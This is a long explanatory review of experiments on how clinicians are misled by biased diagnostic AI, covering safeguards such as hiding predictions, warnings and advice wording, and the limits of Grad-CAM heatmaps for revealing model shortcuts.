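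Hiding some predictions could also change how people treat the rest. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a personal finance experiment in which an AI sometimes withheld advice. People who considered themselves experts accepted its remaining advice more often as a result, while others tended to accept it less often. The Michigan clinicians showed no sign of either effect. On the predictions that stayed visible, their accuracy rose from 80% without AI to 85% in the group that saw every prediction and 86% in the group that saw deferrals.

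### Physicians compared with nurse practitioners and physician assistants

About a quarter of the Michigan participants, 66 people, were nurse practitioners or physician assistants, whose medical training is shorter than physicians'. Bad predictions cut their diagnostic accuracy from 72% to 51%, and hiding the predictions raised it to 66%. Physicians' accuracy fell from 65% to 59% with the bad predictions and rose to 63% when they were hidden.

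Nurse practitioners and physician assistants typically work under a physician's supervision, so Jabbour and colleagues suggest they may be less confident in their own judgment or more used to agreeing with someone else's diagnosis. That may be so, but they did better than the physicians when both groups worked alone, which would be unexpected if less training were the only cause. The comparison was exploratory, and the team did not test it for significance because the groups were too small. The 95% confidence interval around the 51% runs from 35% to 67%.

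The revised paper also divides participants by whether they had used AI before. Bad predictions lowered performance by 9 points in the experienced group and 10 in the inexperienced group, so prior use of AI did not appear to protect against them.

### Leaving the advice visible with a warning

Bondi and colleagues also tested a less drastic safeguard, showing participants the doubtful advice with a warning that it was doubtful. Their averages imply that participants who saw both the AI's prediction and the deferral message were right about 59% of the time, three percentage points less often than those who saw the message alone. The prediction swayed some participants despite the warning.

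Language models give their advice as a page of text, so physicians have more to read besides the warning. In the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations lowered physicians' scores by 14 points despite their training. The group designed a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, to test whether warnings at the moment of use would work better than training. Syfrah (2026) reproduces the second trial's registration.

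The plan was for 50 physicians in Pakistan, each with at least ten hours of training in language models, to diagnose six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contain deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians see the recommendations as they are. For the other half, the panel opens with ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical datasets, followed by a colored signal for the case at hand:

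- **Red** if the system's confidence in this case is below that average.
- **Orange** if it is at or above the average but short of 100%.
- **Green** if the ensemble, a set of model outputs that the system compares, agrees completely. Even then the physician sees a general caution.

The scoring covers the same things as in the first trial. The top diagnosis is worth the most points, 18 for the best answer and nine for a reasonable one.

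The registration dates from before the trial finished and contains no results. Physicians get both warnings together, so a benefit could be due to either. Like the first trial, this one has no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with warnings do as well as they would without AI. A warning that makes physicians reject all the AI's advice would appear to work on the three altered cases, so the three unaltered ones matter just as much.

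A bigger difficulty is that the researchers introduced the errors themselves, while the color-coded confidence signal is supposed to reflect agreement among model outputs. If the signal is red on the altered cases, the trial tests whether physicians heed a correct warning, not whether a real system would have given one. If every output in the ensemble shared a bias toward overrating pneumonia in the elderly, the outputs would agree, the signal would be green, and physicians would have a new reason to trust the mistake.

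Stating an AI's average accuracy could also reassure people instead of warning them, depending on the wording. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, researchers gave 175 university students a mock diagnostic task with an AI. They told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was correct 80% of the time, and a third nothing about its accuracy. According to the paper's full title, warnings reduced the bias that people picked up from the AI. Unlike doctors, the students had no medical knowledge to fall back on once they doubted the advice.

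### Instructions and descriptions

Rewording the AI's advice takes almost no effort, and in one experiment it made a large difference. For *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described him as African-American or white, and whether it indicated that he was Muslim.

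The advice came from GPT-2, an early language model that the team had deliberately biased by training it further on 2,000 short sentences. It recommended the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men, a systematic bias like that of the Michigan models of 2023. Some participants received its advice as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others received it as a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). They saw no flag when the instruction would have been to send medical help. Further groups had an unbiased model or no AI.

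The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, where 1 means no difference between the groups of men. If clinicians called the police on 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 40% of African-American men in the same situations.

| | African-American, against white | Muslim, against religion not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, no AI | 0.84 | 0.85 |
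| Clinicians, biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Clinicians, biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, no AI | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Non-experts, biased instruction | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Non-experts, biased flag | 1.02 | 0.83 |

All four ratios under biased instructions were significantly above 1, and none of the others differed significantly from 1. Adam and colleagues conclude that descriptive flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgment. But a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in another do not show that the two groups differ. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that clinicians' ratios under instructions and flags differ by more than chance would easily produce for Muslim men (1.49 against 0.79) but not for African-American men (1.54 against 1.12).

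The evidence on whether people followed the advice at all is stronger. A biased instruction to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician would do so by 2.82, while the equivalent flag had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.87). Clinicians did respond to flags from the unbiased model (odds ratio 1.57), and the researchers speculate that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians stopped finding it reasonable. Non-experts did not respond detectably to flags from either model. For them, at least, the flags seem to have avoided harm by not influencing decisions, which also makes them useless when the model is right.

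The decision was only partly medical, and the experiment had no correct answers, so it measured unequal treatment rather than accuracy. Adam and colleagues also acknowledge that explicitly stating a man's race or religion may have led participants to guard against bias, in which case the participants' unaided judgment was less fair than it looked.

The same rewording probably would not have helped in Michigan, because the advice there was already descriptive. Clinicians in the 2023 study saw scores with no instruction to treat anyone, and the biased scores still misled them. Adam and colleagues compare risk scores to their flags. The results may differ because a flag for violence leaves open whether to call the police, while a pneumonia score of 85 out of 100 practically answers how likely pneumonia is.

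In a later experiment, the most direct wording worked best. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, but the AI did poorly on complicated patients like these, though it did well on sepsis patients in general. Each physician saw the AI's advice as one recommended treatment, as two or three options to consider, or as one to three options to avoid.

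In 47.1% of decisions made without AI, physicians chose a treatment that an expert panel had rated best. The figure was 56.3% when the AI gave a single recommendation, 47.9% when it gave options to consider and 42.9% when it gave options to avoid. The difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was significant, but no format differed significantly from working without AI. If physicians had always followed the single recommendation, they would have chosen a best-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time.

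Physicians did better than the advice largely by adjusting it. When the recommendation was poor, they often picked a neighboring treatment, for example by accepting the suggested fluids but changing the vasopressors. Sivaraman and colleagues think a single recommendation is quick to read and prompts physicians to reconsider the patient, whereas a list takes effort to interpret. When the AI told physicians only what to avoid, and the treatments it named were good ones, the share of physicians choosing one of them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

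This does not refute Adam and colleagues. Participants in the crisis hotline experiment could only send medical help or call the police, whereas physicians treating sepsis could follow the advice in part. An instruction is presumably more dangerous when people can only obey or reject it, as when they must diagnose a condition as present or absent.

### What hiding predictions gains over a heatmap

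Only the two Michigan experiments allow a reasonably direct comparison between hiding bad predictions and showing heatmaps. The same team ran both, using the same task and similar clinicians, and the losses were almost the same size. Heatmaps recovered a nonsignificant 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, or about a fifth, as Healthcare Dive reported, while hiding the bad predictions recovered about four-fifths. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but hiding still looks clearly better.

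However, the comparison somewhat favored hiding predictions over showing heatmaps. The heatmaps had to help clinicians find the error, while the researchers hid predictions they already knew were mostly wrong. A hospital that knew this could correct the predictions instead of hiding them. The biased models of 2023 also always found too much disease, whereas the later model erred in both directions. Since hiding predictions mainly prevented false diagnoses, it might have recovered even more of the accuracy lost in 2023.

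The other experiments cannot be compared in points of diagnostic accuracy. Adam and colleagues measured a disparity in police calls on a crisis hotline, and the disparity ratio's return to 1 is encouraging. Sivaraman and colleagues found no significant loss for a safeguard to recover.

Hiding predictions would be most practical where a hospital already knows which patients a bias affects. If an audit showed that a model overestimated the likelihood of pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over, the hospital could hide the pneumonia score for all of them without knowing who was ill. Fewer of them would get unnecessary antibiotics. But some would have pneumonia, and if their doctors responded as the Michigan clinicians did, more of those with pneumonia would go untreated than if the hospital had never installed the model.

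## Tests of whether heatmaps can reveal a biased model

A hospital can hide a biased model's scores only after someone has found the bias. Heatmaps are meant to help people find it, but clinicians in the Michigan experiment of 2023 gained little from them. The clinicians may have misread the heatmaps, or the heatmaps may not have contained enough information to reveal the bias. One way to separate these possibilities is to ask which biases a perfect reader could catch, meaning someone who studies every heatmap and knows exactly how the software produced it.

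### How Grad-CAM produces a heatmap

A convolutional neural network, the usual kind of model for X-rays, passes an image through many layers that respond to patterns. The last of these layers produces small grids called feature maps, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image. The network that Jabbour and colleagues used in 2020 combined 1,024 feature maps into a score for each disease.

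Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, calculate the heatmap from these grids in five steps:

1. Choose a score, such as the one for pneumonia, and find its gradient for every cell of every feature map. The gradient is how fast the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients across each feature map. This gives each map one weight, which is positive if its pattern tends to raise the pneumonia score and negative if it tends to lower it.
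3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results together.
4. Replace every negative number with zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and color it.

In symbols, *y* is the score, *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the number in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, and *Z* is the number of cells in a map:

*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

heatmap(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

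Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each a 2×2 grid whose cells each cover a quarter of the X-ray. The gradients of the pneumonia score for the four cells of map 1 are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and their average, 0.5, is the map's weight. For map 2, the gradients are −0.3, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.2, so its weight is −0.2.

| Quarter of the X-ray | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Heatmap |
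|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The top right quarter of the heatmap is bright, the bottom right is dimmer, and the left side is dark. The top left contains a pattern that lowers the pneumonia score and the bottom left contains nothing, but they look the same, so a reader can't tell evidence against pneumonia from no evidence.

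Real feature maps are finer than this, but still coarse. Those in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used were 14 cells by 14. If such a map were stretched over an X-ray 512 pixels wide, each cell would cover a square about 37 pixels across. Enlarging the map gives the colored cloud its smooth edges but adds no detail.

### Where the evidence is and what it is

Neither the table nor the heatmap shows which pattern map 1 responds to. It could be cloudy lung tissue, which is a real sign of pneumonia, or a plastic tube lying over the same part of the lung. If the numbers are the same, the heatmap is identical in both cases.

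Chest drains are a real shortcut that a heatmap might not reveal. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, so many of the X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" also show a drain, and a model can learn to rely on it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two large public datasets when the researchers excluded images with drains. Such a model is most likely to miss patients who haven't been treated yet. The drain is usually on the same side of the chest as the collapsed lung, so a heatmap centered on it would look reasonable.

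A heatmap in the wrong place can be ambiguous too. In 2020, Jabbour and colleagues trained a network to predict from a chest X-ray whether a patient had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Grad-CAM highlighted joints and the edges of bones, much as it did for a network trained to predict age. The similarity led the researchers to suspect that the insurance network was really estimating age, but they needed a separate calculation to support this. It showed that age alone predicted insurance status as well as the network did (0.70 on the scale where 0.5 is guesswork).

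### The three Michigan biases

The age bias is the easiest for a heatmap to expose, because the signs of age are in the bones and pneumonia is in the lungs. In the example that the University of Michigan published, the lungs are unmarked, so a perfect reader would conclude that the pneumonia score had little to do with them. The heatmap's coarse grid could still make this bias harder to see, because ribs cross the lungs on a flat image and highlighting over a rib also covers the lung behind it.

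Bias based on body mass is harder to spot in a heatmap. Fat at the sides of the chest is easy to see, but there is also fat in front of and behind the lungs. Heart failure often enlarges the heart, so a heatmap that highlights something outside the lungs is not automatically suspicious. The reader would have to recognize that the highlighted area was fat and not the edge of a large heart.

The filters in the 2020 study smoothed the whole picture, so they had no specific location for a heatmap to mark. A network could tell two strengths of smoothing apart with a score of 0.98 for the easiest pair and 0.73 for the hardest. Grad-CAM still produces a heatmap for a model that relies on such a filter. The color falls wherever the relevant feature maps are strongest, which might be along the ribs or among the blood vessels of the lungs. A heatmap with color on the lungs looks like one for real disease.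 If the color falls elsewhere, a perfect reader might distrust the model's score but could not tell from the heatmap that the filter was the cause.

This roughly limits how much the heatmaps could have helped in the 2023 experiment. Suppose the three biases did equal harm, and heatmaps undid all the harm from age and body mass but none from the filter. Clinicians would have recovered two-thirds of the 11.3 points they lost, or about 7.5, but they recovered only 2.3. Grad-CAM's failure to reveal the filter therefore explains at most part of the disappointing result, and it doesn't explain why heatmaps over the collarbones failed to deter clinicians from following the model.

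Biases with no specific location in the image also occur in unaltered data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to a single image property, such as sharpness. Researchers used them to test whether that property alone could separate X-rays with COVID-19 from those without it. Either sharpness or contrast was enough to do so in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists. The researchers found no such shortcuts in three other datasets, which medical professionals had curated.

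### Whether a heatmap depends on the model

Using a heatmap to detect a biased model assumes that the heatmap accurately reflects the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a minimal version of that assumption in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. (A saliency map is a heatmap or similar picture showing which parts of an image matter to a model.) They replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. By the end, each network had lost everything it had learned, so an accurate explanation should have changed completely.

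Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which produces crisp outlines, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods, stayed the same. The unchanged heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in any picture without using a trained model. A doctor could have found such an image convincing.

In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize the answers. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed in this test too, becoming more disconnected.

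The 2018 paper reasonably lists Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but on one measure of image similarity, Grad-CAM's heatmaps from the randomized network scored about as high as those from the two methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result can depend on the task, since Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the checks.

A heatmap method that fails this check is unreliable, but one that passes may still be inaccurate, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. Researchers still use the check in this limited role. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of image model.

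Selvaraju and colleagues had tried to measure accuracy more directly. They covered one patch of an image at a time, recorded how much the model's score changed, and compared the result with the heatmap. Across 2,510 everyday photographs, the average rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both methods put the patches in the same order of importance and 0 would mean no relationship. The older methods they tested scored between 0.168 and 0.220. Grad-CAM was therefore the most faithful of the group, but its agreement with the covering test was weak. (Covering a patch is an imperfect standard, because a gray square can itself confuse a model.)

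### Planted shortcuts that the user doesn't know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, came closer to the Michigan question by planting shortcuts in the training images. They used knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays from which the model had to estimate bone age. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and appeared only on images from one class. A model counted as flawed if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if it moved less than 10%.

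The researchers then compared heatmaps from four methods, not including Grad-CAM, with an ideal heatmap that marked only the shortcut. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 means the two look identical. On hand X-rays with the tag, the flawed models' heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so the heatmaps did highlight the tag.

But the heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the model was sound. On the hand X-rays, the similarity for sound models was between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.71 with the flawed model and 0.76 with the sound one. An engineer seeing the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it.

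All four methods did poorly at revealing the blurred background. The blur covered only part of the image, so it should have been easier to show on a heatmap than Michigan's filter.

The paper also concludes that heatmaps of images without the shortcut would not alert anyone to a flawed model. Its results support this less clearly, because on the hand X-rays three of the four methods produced heatmaps that differed considerably between the flawed and sound models (a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39). The conclusion still seems right in practice, since an engineer with a flawed model doesn't usually have a sound copy to compare it with.

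### Heatmaps compared with radiologists' outlines

When a model is right for medical reasons, its heatmap should cover the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the standard, and three others outlined it independently to show how closely one expert matches another.

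Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods in general but still fell short of the radiologists. Its overlap with the standard was 26.6% worse than theirs on average. Its brightest point also fell inside the standard outline less often, by 29.4% in relative terms. The averages conceal a wide range:

- **Lung lesions**, which are often small, had the largest gap, with 76.2% less overlap than the radiologists achieved.
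- **Consolidation**, the filling of air spaces that is typical of pneumonia, had 56.1% more overlap than the radiologists achieved.
- **Support devices**, such as tubes and pacemakers, were among the findings that the model identified best (0.969 on the scale where 1 is perfect), yet the heatmap's brightest point was on the device only 35.7% of the time.

The result for devices matters most for detecting shortcuts. The model almost certainly had to use the device to give the right answer, yet the heatmap usually peaked somewhere else. If a model used a tube as a shortcut to diagnose a disease, that shortcut could be just as hard to spot in a heatmap.

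For most findings, a heatmap that misses the lesion is hard to interpret, because the method may have misrepresented a good model or accurately represented a bad one. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. They also left out pneumonia, because it is a clinical diagnosis that a radiologist can't simply outline on a film. Doctors in the Michigan experiment therefore had no exact reference for where the color should be for pneumonia, one of the experiment's three diseases. According to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, the team concluded that such maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

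Newer results can look much better. In a 2026 study, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM's brightest point was inside the radiologists' outline 91% of the time across 912 images. CT shows the chest in slices, so ribs and the heart don't hide a tumor as they can on an X-ray. The 91% figure shows that heatmaps can locate a compact tumor when the model is good, but not what they highlight when a model has learned a shortcut.

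### The case for giving heatmaps to developers

Defenders of heatmaps can reply that developers should be using them, rather than clinicians looking at one patient. A developer can examine hundreds of cases, notice that the heatmaps repeatedly highlight the same irrelevant spot, and fix the model before any doctor sees it.

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a model to distinguish doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It was right on only 82% of new test images. The heatmaps centered on faces and hair, which led the team to count the men and women in the training pictures. They found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the pictures by gender, accuracy rose to 90%.

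The best medical example is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). The researchers rebuilt the kind of model that many groups were then publishing, using X-rays of COVID-19 patients from journal figures and websites, and X-rays of healthy or otherwise ill patients from a single American hospital. The model did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Heatmaps often highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image borders, arrows drawn on the figures, and the small letters marking the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the two sources.

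Besides examining heatmaps, the team swapped the letters between a COVID-19 film and a film without it, and the model's estimate for each film moved toward the class its new letter came from. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. When the team moved the collarbone area to the top border of a film, to imitate a difference in how the two sources positioned patients, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose.

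The study by DeGrave and colleagues supports the claim that heatmaps are a good way to form suspicions about a model, for people who can test those suspicions. This is narrower than their conclusion that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Both teams had reason to be suspicious before they looked at the heatmaps, because their models had done badly on new images. Both shortcuts were also visible objects in definite places.

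People with some technical background do less well when they have only the heatmaps. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. For flawed models, the median rating on a five-point scale was 4 without explanations and 3 with heatmaps, which was not low enough to reject the model. These medians were the same whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The only group that rejected the flawed models had received both a warning and a different kind of explanation, which tests whether a concept named in advance affects the output.

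Averaging heatmaps over many cases is a poor way to find a shortcut that affects few images. In *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, researchers averaged the heatmaps from two batches of 200 chest X-rays, saw that the color was mostly over the lungs, and inferred that the model did not use shortcuts at the borders. But if a marker in the corner drove the prediction on one film in 20, its color in the average would be only 5% as strong as on those films. The average also can't rule out a drain or a filter as a shortcut.

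Heatmaps have highlighted the right area even when bias was present. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which a network's heatmaps, made with a method other than Grad-CAM, matched areas that radiologists considered important, but their experiments still found bias from the image databases.

### How developers check models in 2025 and 2026

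Grad-CAM remains a standard choice for heatmaps. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (2026) found that 47 of 127 studies used an explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM.

In *PulmoX-Net*, a May 2026 paper on a chest X-ray model, clinicians reviewed 100 of the model's heatmaps and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. The highlighted area was completely or partly on the lungs or chest in 93% of them, but in 9% it appeared to follow an artifact in the image. The paper warns that the heatmaps show location only coarsely. A bigger limitation is that all 100 came from images the model had classified correctly, so the review left out any that a shortcut had caused it to get wrong.

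Some researchers have recently looked for shortcuts in the data instead. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software from 2025 that checks large collections of X-rays for problems such as text annotations and unusual positioning before anyone trains a model on them. The software can catch faults that a heatmap would never show, but only if someone thought to include a check for them.

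In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) are highly critical of explanations calculated after a model has answered, but they accept that the tools are useful for debugging. They object to presenting the results to users as the model's reasons for its answer, and would rather have experts verify the outputs.

That advice fits the Michigan models well. A developer who suspected the COPD model could have run the same X-ray through it with and without the filter and seen the score jump, without needing a heatmap. A doctor with only one X-ray and one score can't run that test.

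## How clinicians read and use explanations

A doctor can't rerun the model, but can notice that its heatmap covers the collarbones. Clinicians in the 2023 Michigan experiment saw such heatmaps, yet their accuracy hardly recovered. There are at least five possible reasons. Clinicians may not know what a heatmap means, or may not suspect that a model could be biased. They may judge an explanation by whether it agrees with the diagnosis they already have. Checking may seem to take more effort than it is worth. Or the bias may become visible only over many patients, and each clinician encountered it three times. Several of these reasons could apply at once, but they lead to different predictions.

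### Understanding what the colors and bars mean

If clinicians simply can't read explanations, a short lesson should help, and people with more relevant knowledge should do better.

Some clinicians do misread them. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 German cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist about a model that uses seven blood measurements to predict whether a patient's heart failure is about to worsen. Each interviewee saw the same prediction explained in three ways:

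- **A bar chart** of how far each blood value had pushed the risk up or down.
- **A table of counterfactuals**, meaning altered blood values that would have led the model to a different risk.
- **A short rule** with thresholds for two blood values.

Fourteen of the 15 participants said the chart helped them understand the prediction, but seven were also unsure at some point what the chart's values meant. A brief explanation cleared up this confusion. Six mistook the table's three rows, which were separate what-if scenarios, for one patient's results over time.

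People's sense that they understand an explanation is a poor guide to whether they do. Ud Din and colleagues describe a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps as highly understandable, but such a survey can't show whether the clinicians understood them correctly. Even an accurate-sounding description can mislead. The color in a heatmap marks the places that raised the score, but the University of Michigan calls the heatmap a representation of "where the AI model was looking". A clinician who took this literally might see color on the vertebrae and conclude that the model had looked over the whole film, as a careful radiologist would.

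The evidence supports the second prediction less well. In the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, heatmaps did not protect radiologists from wrong suggestions, even though radiologists are experts in where disease should appear. In the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, about half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, but the participants as a group still did not reject flawed models after seeing their heatmaps. Neither study tests the prediction directly. A direct test would involve teaching a random half of the clinicians to read heatmaps before showing them the biased model.

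### Expecting the model to be biased

*AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that about two-thirds of the Michigan participants did not know that models could be biased by demographics. These participants therefore had little reason to look for such bias.

Interviews suggest that doctors expect AI to make mistakes, but more often because it lacks information about the patient than because its training data is unrepresentative. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, showed ten physicians a mock-up of an AI that recommends drug doses and asked what mistakes it might make. Five named things the data would not capture, such as a physical examination, a conversation at the bedside or a patient's social circumstances. Only two said the training data might not represent their patients. A doctor who expects a model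 to miss something will look at the patient for whatever it missed. That is sensible, but it doesn't involve the heatmap, which shows only what the model used.

Suspicion may be necessary for catching a biased model, but it doesn't appear to be enough. In the dog-breed study, people who saw heatmaps rated flawed models the same whether or not the researchers had warned them about shortcuts, which suggests that ignorance of bias was not the main obstacle. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they received feedback after every case.

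### Looking for agreement

People often judge a reason by whether it matches what they already think. If clinicians judge explanations this way, an explanation should change how they feel about the model's advice more than how they act on it.

Ten of the 15 people Haas and colleagues interviewed said the bar chart fitted their own clinical reasoning. One cardiologist was pleased to find NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart failure, at the top, because "that matches what I would have guessed at first glance". The study shows what these clinicians liked in an explanation, but it can't show whether they would have spotted a bad one, because it included no wrong advice.

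In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed 24 intensive care clinicians thinking aloud as each treated four patients on screen. The cases came from real sepsis records, and the advice from a real model that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. The researchers picked moments when the model's advice differed from what most clinicians had done. Each participant treated the first patient without AI, the second with only a recommendation, the third with a chart of the five values that most influenced the model's assessment of the patient, and the fourth with a comparison of five possible treatments.

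Compared with the bare recommendation, the chart raised clinicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of its effect on their own confidence by 1.08. But it hardly changed their decisions. Participants chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, and 33% of the time when they had not seen its advice.

The recordings partly explain those averages. Seven clinicians never let the AI affect a decision. When they mentioned its advice, they tended to criticize it and keep their own assessment. Twelve accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected others, for example by taking the advice on fluids but ignoring the advice on vasopressors. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two always followed at least part of it. Several participants wanted the AI to agree with their own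 practice, which they considered better than the average colleague's.

One clinician saw a low blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measure, listed in the chart, could not see why that would be a reason to give fluids instead of vasopressors, and went against the AI. The cases had no agreed right answer, so nobody can say whether this was a good decision, but it shows that a clinician can question a feature explanation and act on the doubt, as advocates of explanations hope. However, Sivaraman and colleagues found that clinicians tended to bring a fixed level of trust to every patient. With a systematically biased model, they would need to trust it for most patients but not for one group.

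The agreement account does not easily explain the Michigan result. Clinicians who only wanted confirmation of their own diagnosis should have been hard to mislead, yet their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw the biased scores. The account works better if clinicians got the diagnosis from the score, which they saw before they answered. Given a high pneumonia score for an 85-year-old, a clinician can usually find something in the record to support it, such as a slightly raised white cell count. By then, the misplaced color on the X-ray is one detail that doesn't fit among several that do.

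### What checking costs and what it repays

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice, though not always a conscious one. Someone with AI advice can accept it without effort, ignore it and do the task alone, or check it. People check when the likely benefit is worth the effort. On this theory, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking substantially easier. They argue that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in many earlier experiments because reading them took about as much work as doing the task.

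They tested this with people recruited online, who were asked which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. For half of the participants, it also highlighted a path to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, people accepted wrong answers about equally often with and without the path. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are tedious to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the path. In further experiments, explanations worked better when they were easier to follow, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones.

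A rough inequality shows the trade-off. Checking is worthwhile when

*q* × *d* × *r* × *B* > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking exposes the error, *r* is the chance of then finding the right answer, *B* is the value of a right answer and *c* is the time and effort checking takes. In the maze study, *q* was 0.2, *d* was close to 1 for anyone who traced the path, and people alone were right 83.5% of the time. A hundred checks would therefore gain about 17 right answers. Suppose a hospital physician believes that one score in ten is wrong and that heatmaps expose a third of the errors. If *r* is 73%, the Michigan baseline, a hundred checks would gain two or three right diagnoses.

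*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stricter claim that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Knowing how the AI reached the answer isn't enough. Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments. In five of them, the explanation allowed verification, for example by quoting a trustworthy passage that contained the answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. There was no such gain in 21 of the other 24 tasks, and in the last three, people did as well without the explanation.

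That pattern is striking, but the authors sorted the studies themselves after the results were published, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of judgment. One of the 24 studies is the sepsis study, which could not have shown a gain in accuracy because its cases had no right answers.

### A heatmap and a feature chart under this theory

The heatmap for the age model in the Michigan study took only a second or two to check, because it highlighted the bones and pneumonia is in the lungs. The theory that explanations help when they take little effort to check seems to predict that this one would help.

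An explanation can expose a model's bias without helping the clinician reach the right diagnosis. A heatmap over the collarbones shows that the score is uninformative, but the score can still be correct. The age model gives every patient aged 80 or over a high score for pneumonia, which is right for those who have the disease. A clinician who discards the score still has to diagnose the patient, which is as hard as before. Fok and Weld discuss a nearly identical example, in which a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung. They agree that this should raise concern, but doubt that such signals often improve decisions, because many wrong answers come with believable reasons and some right answers come with bad ones.

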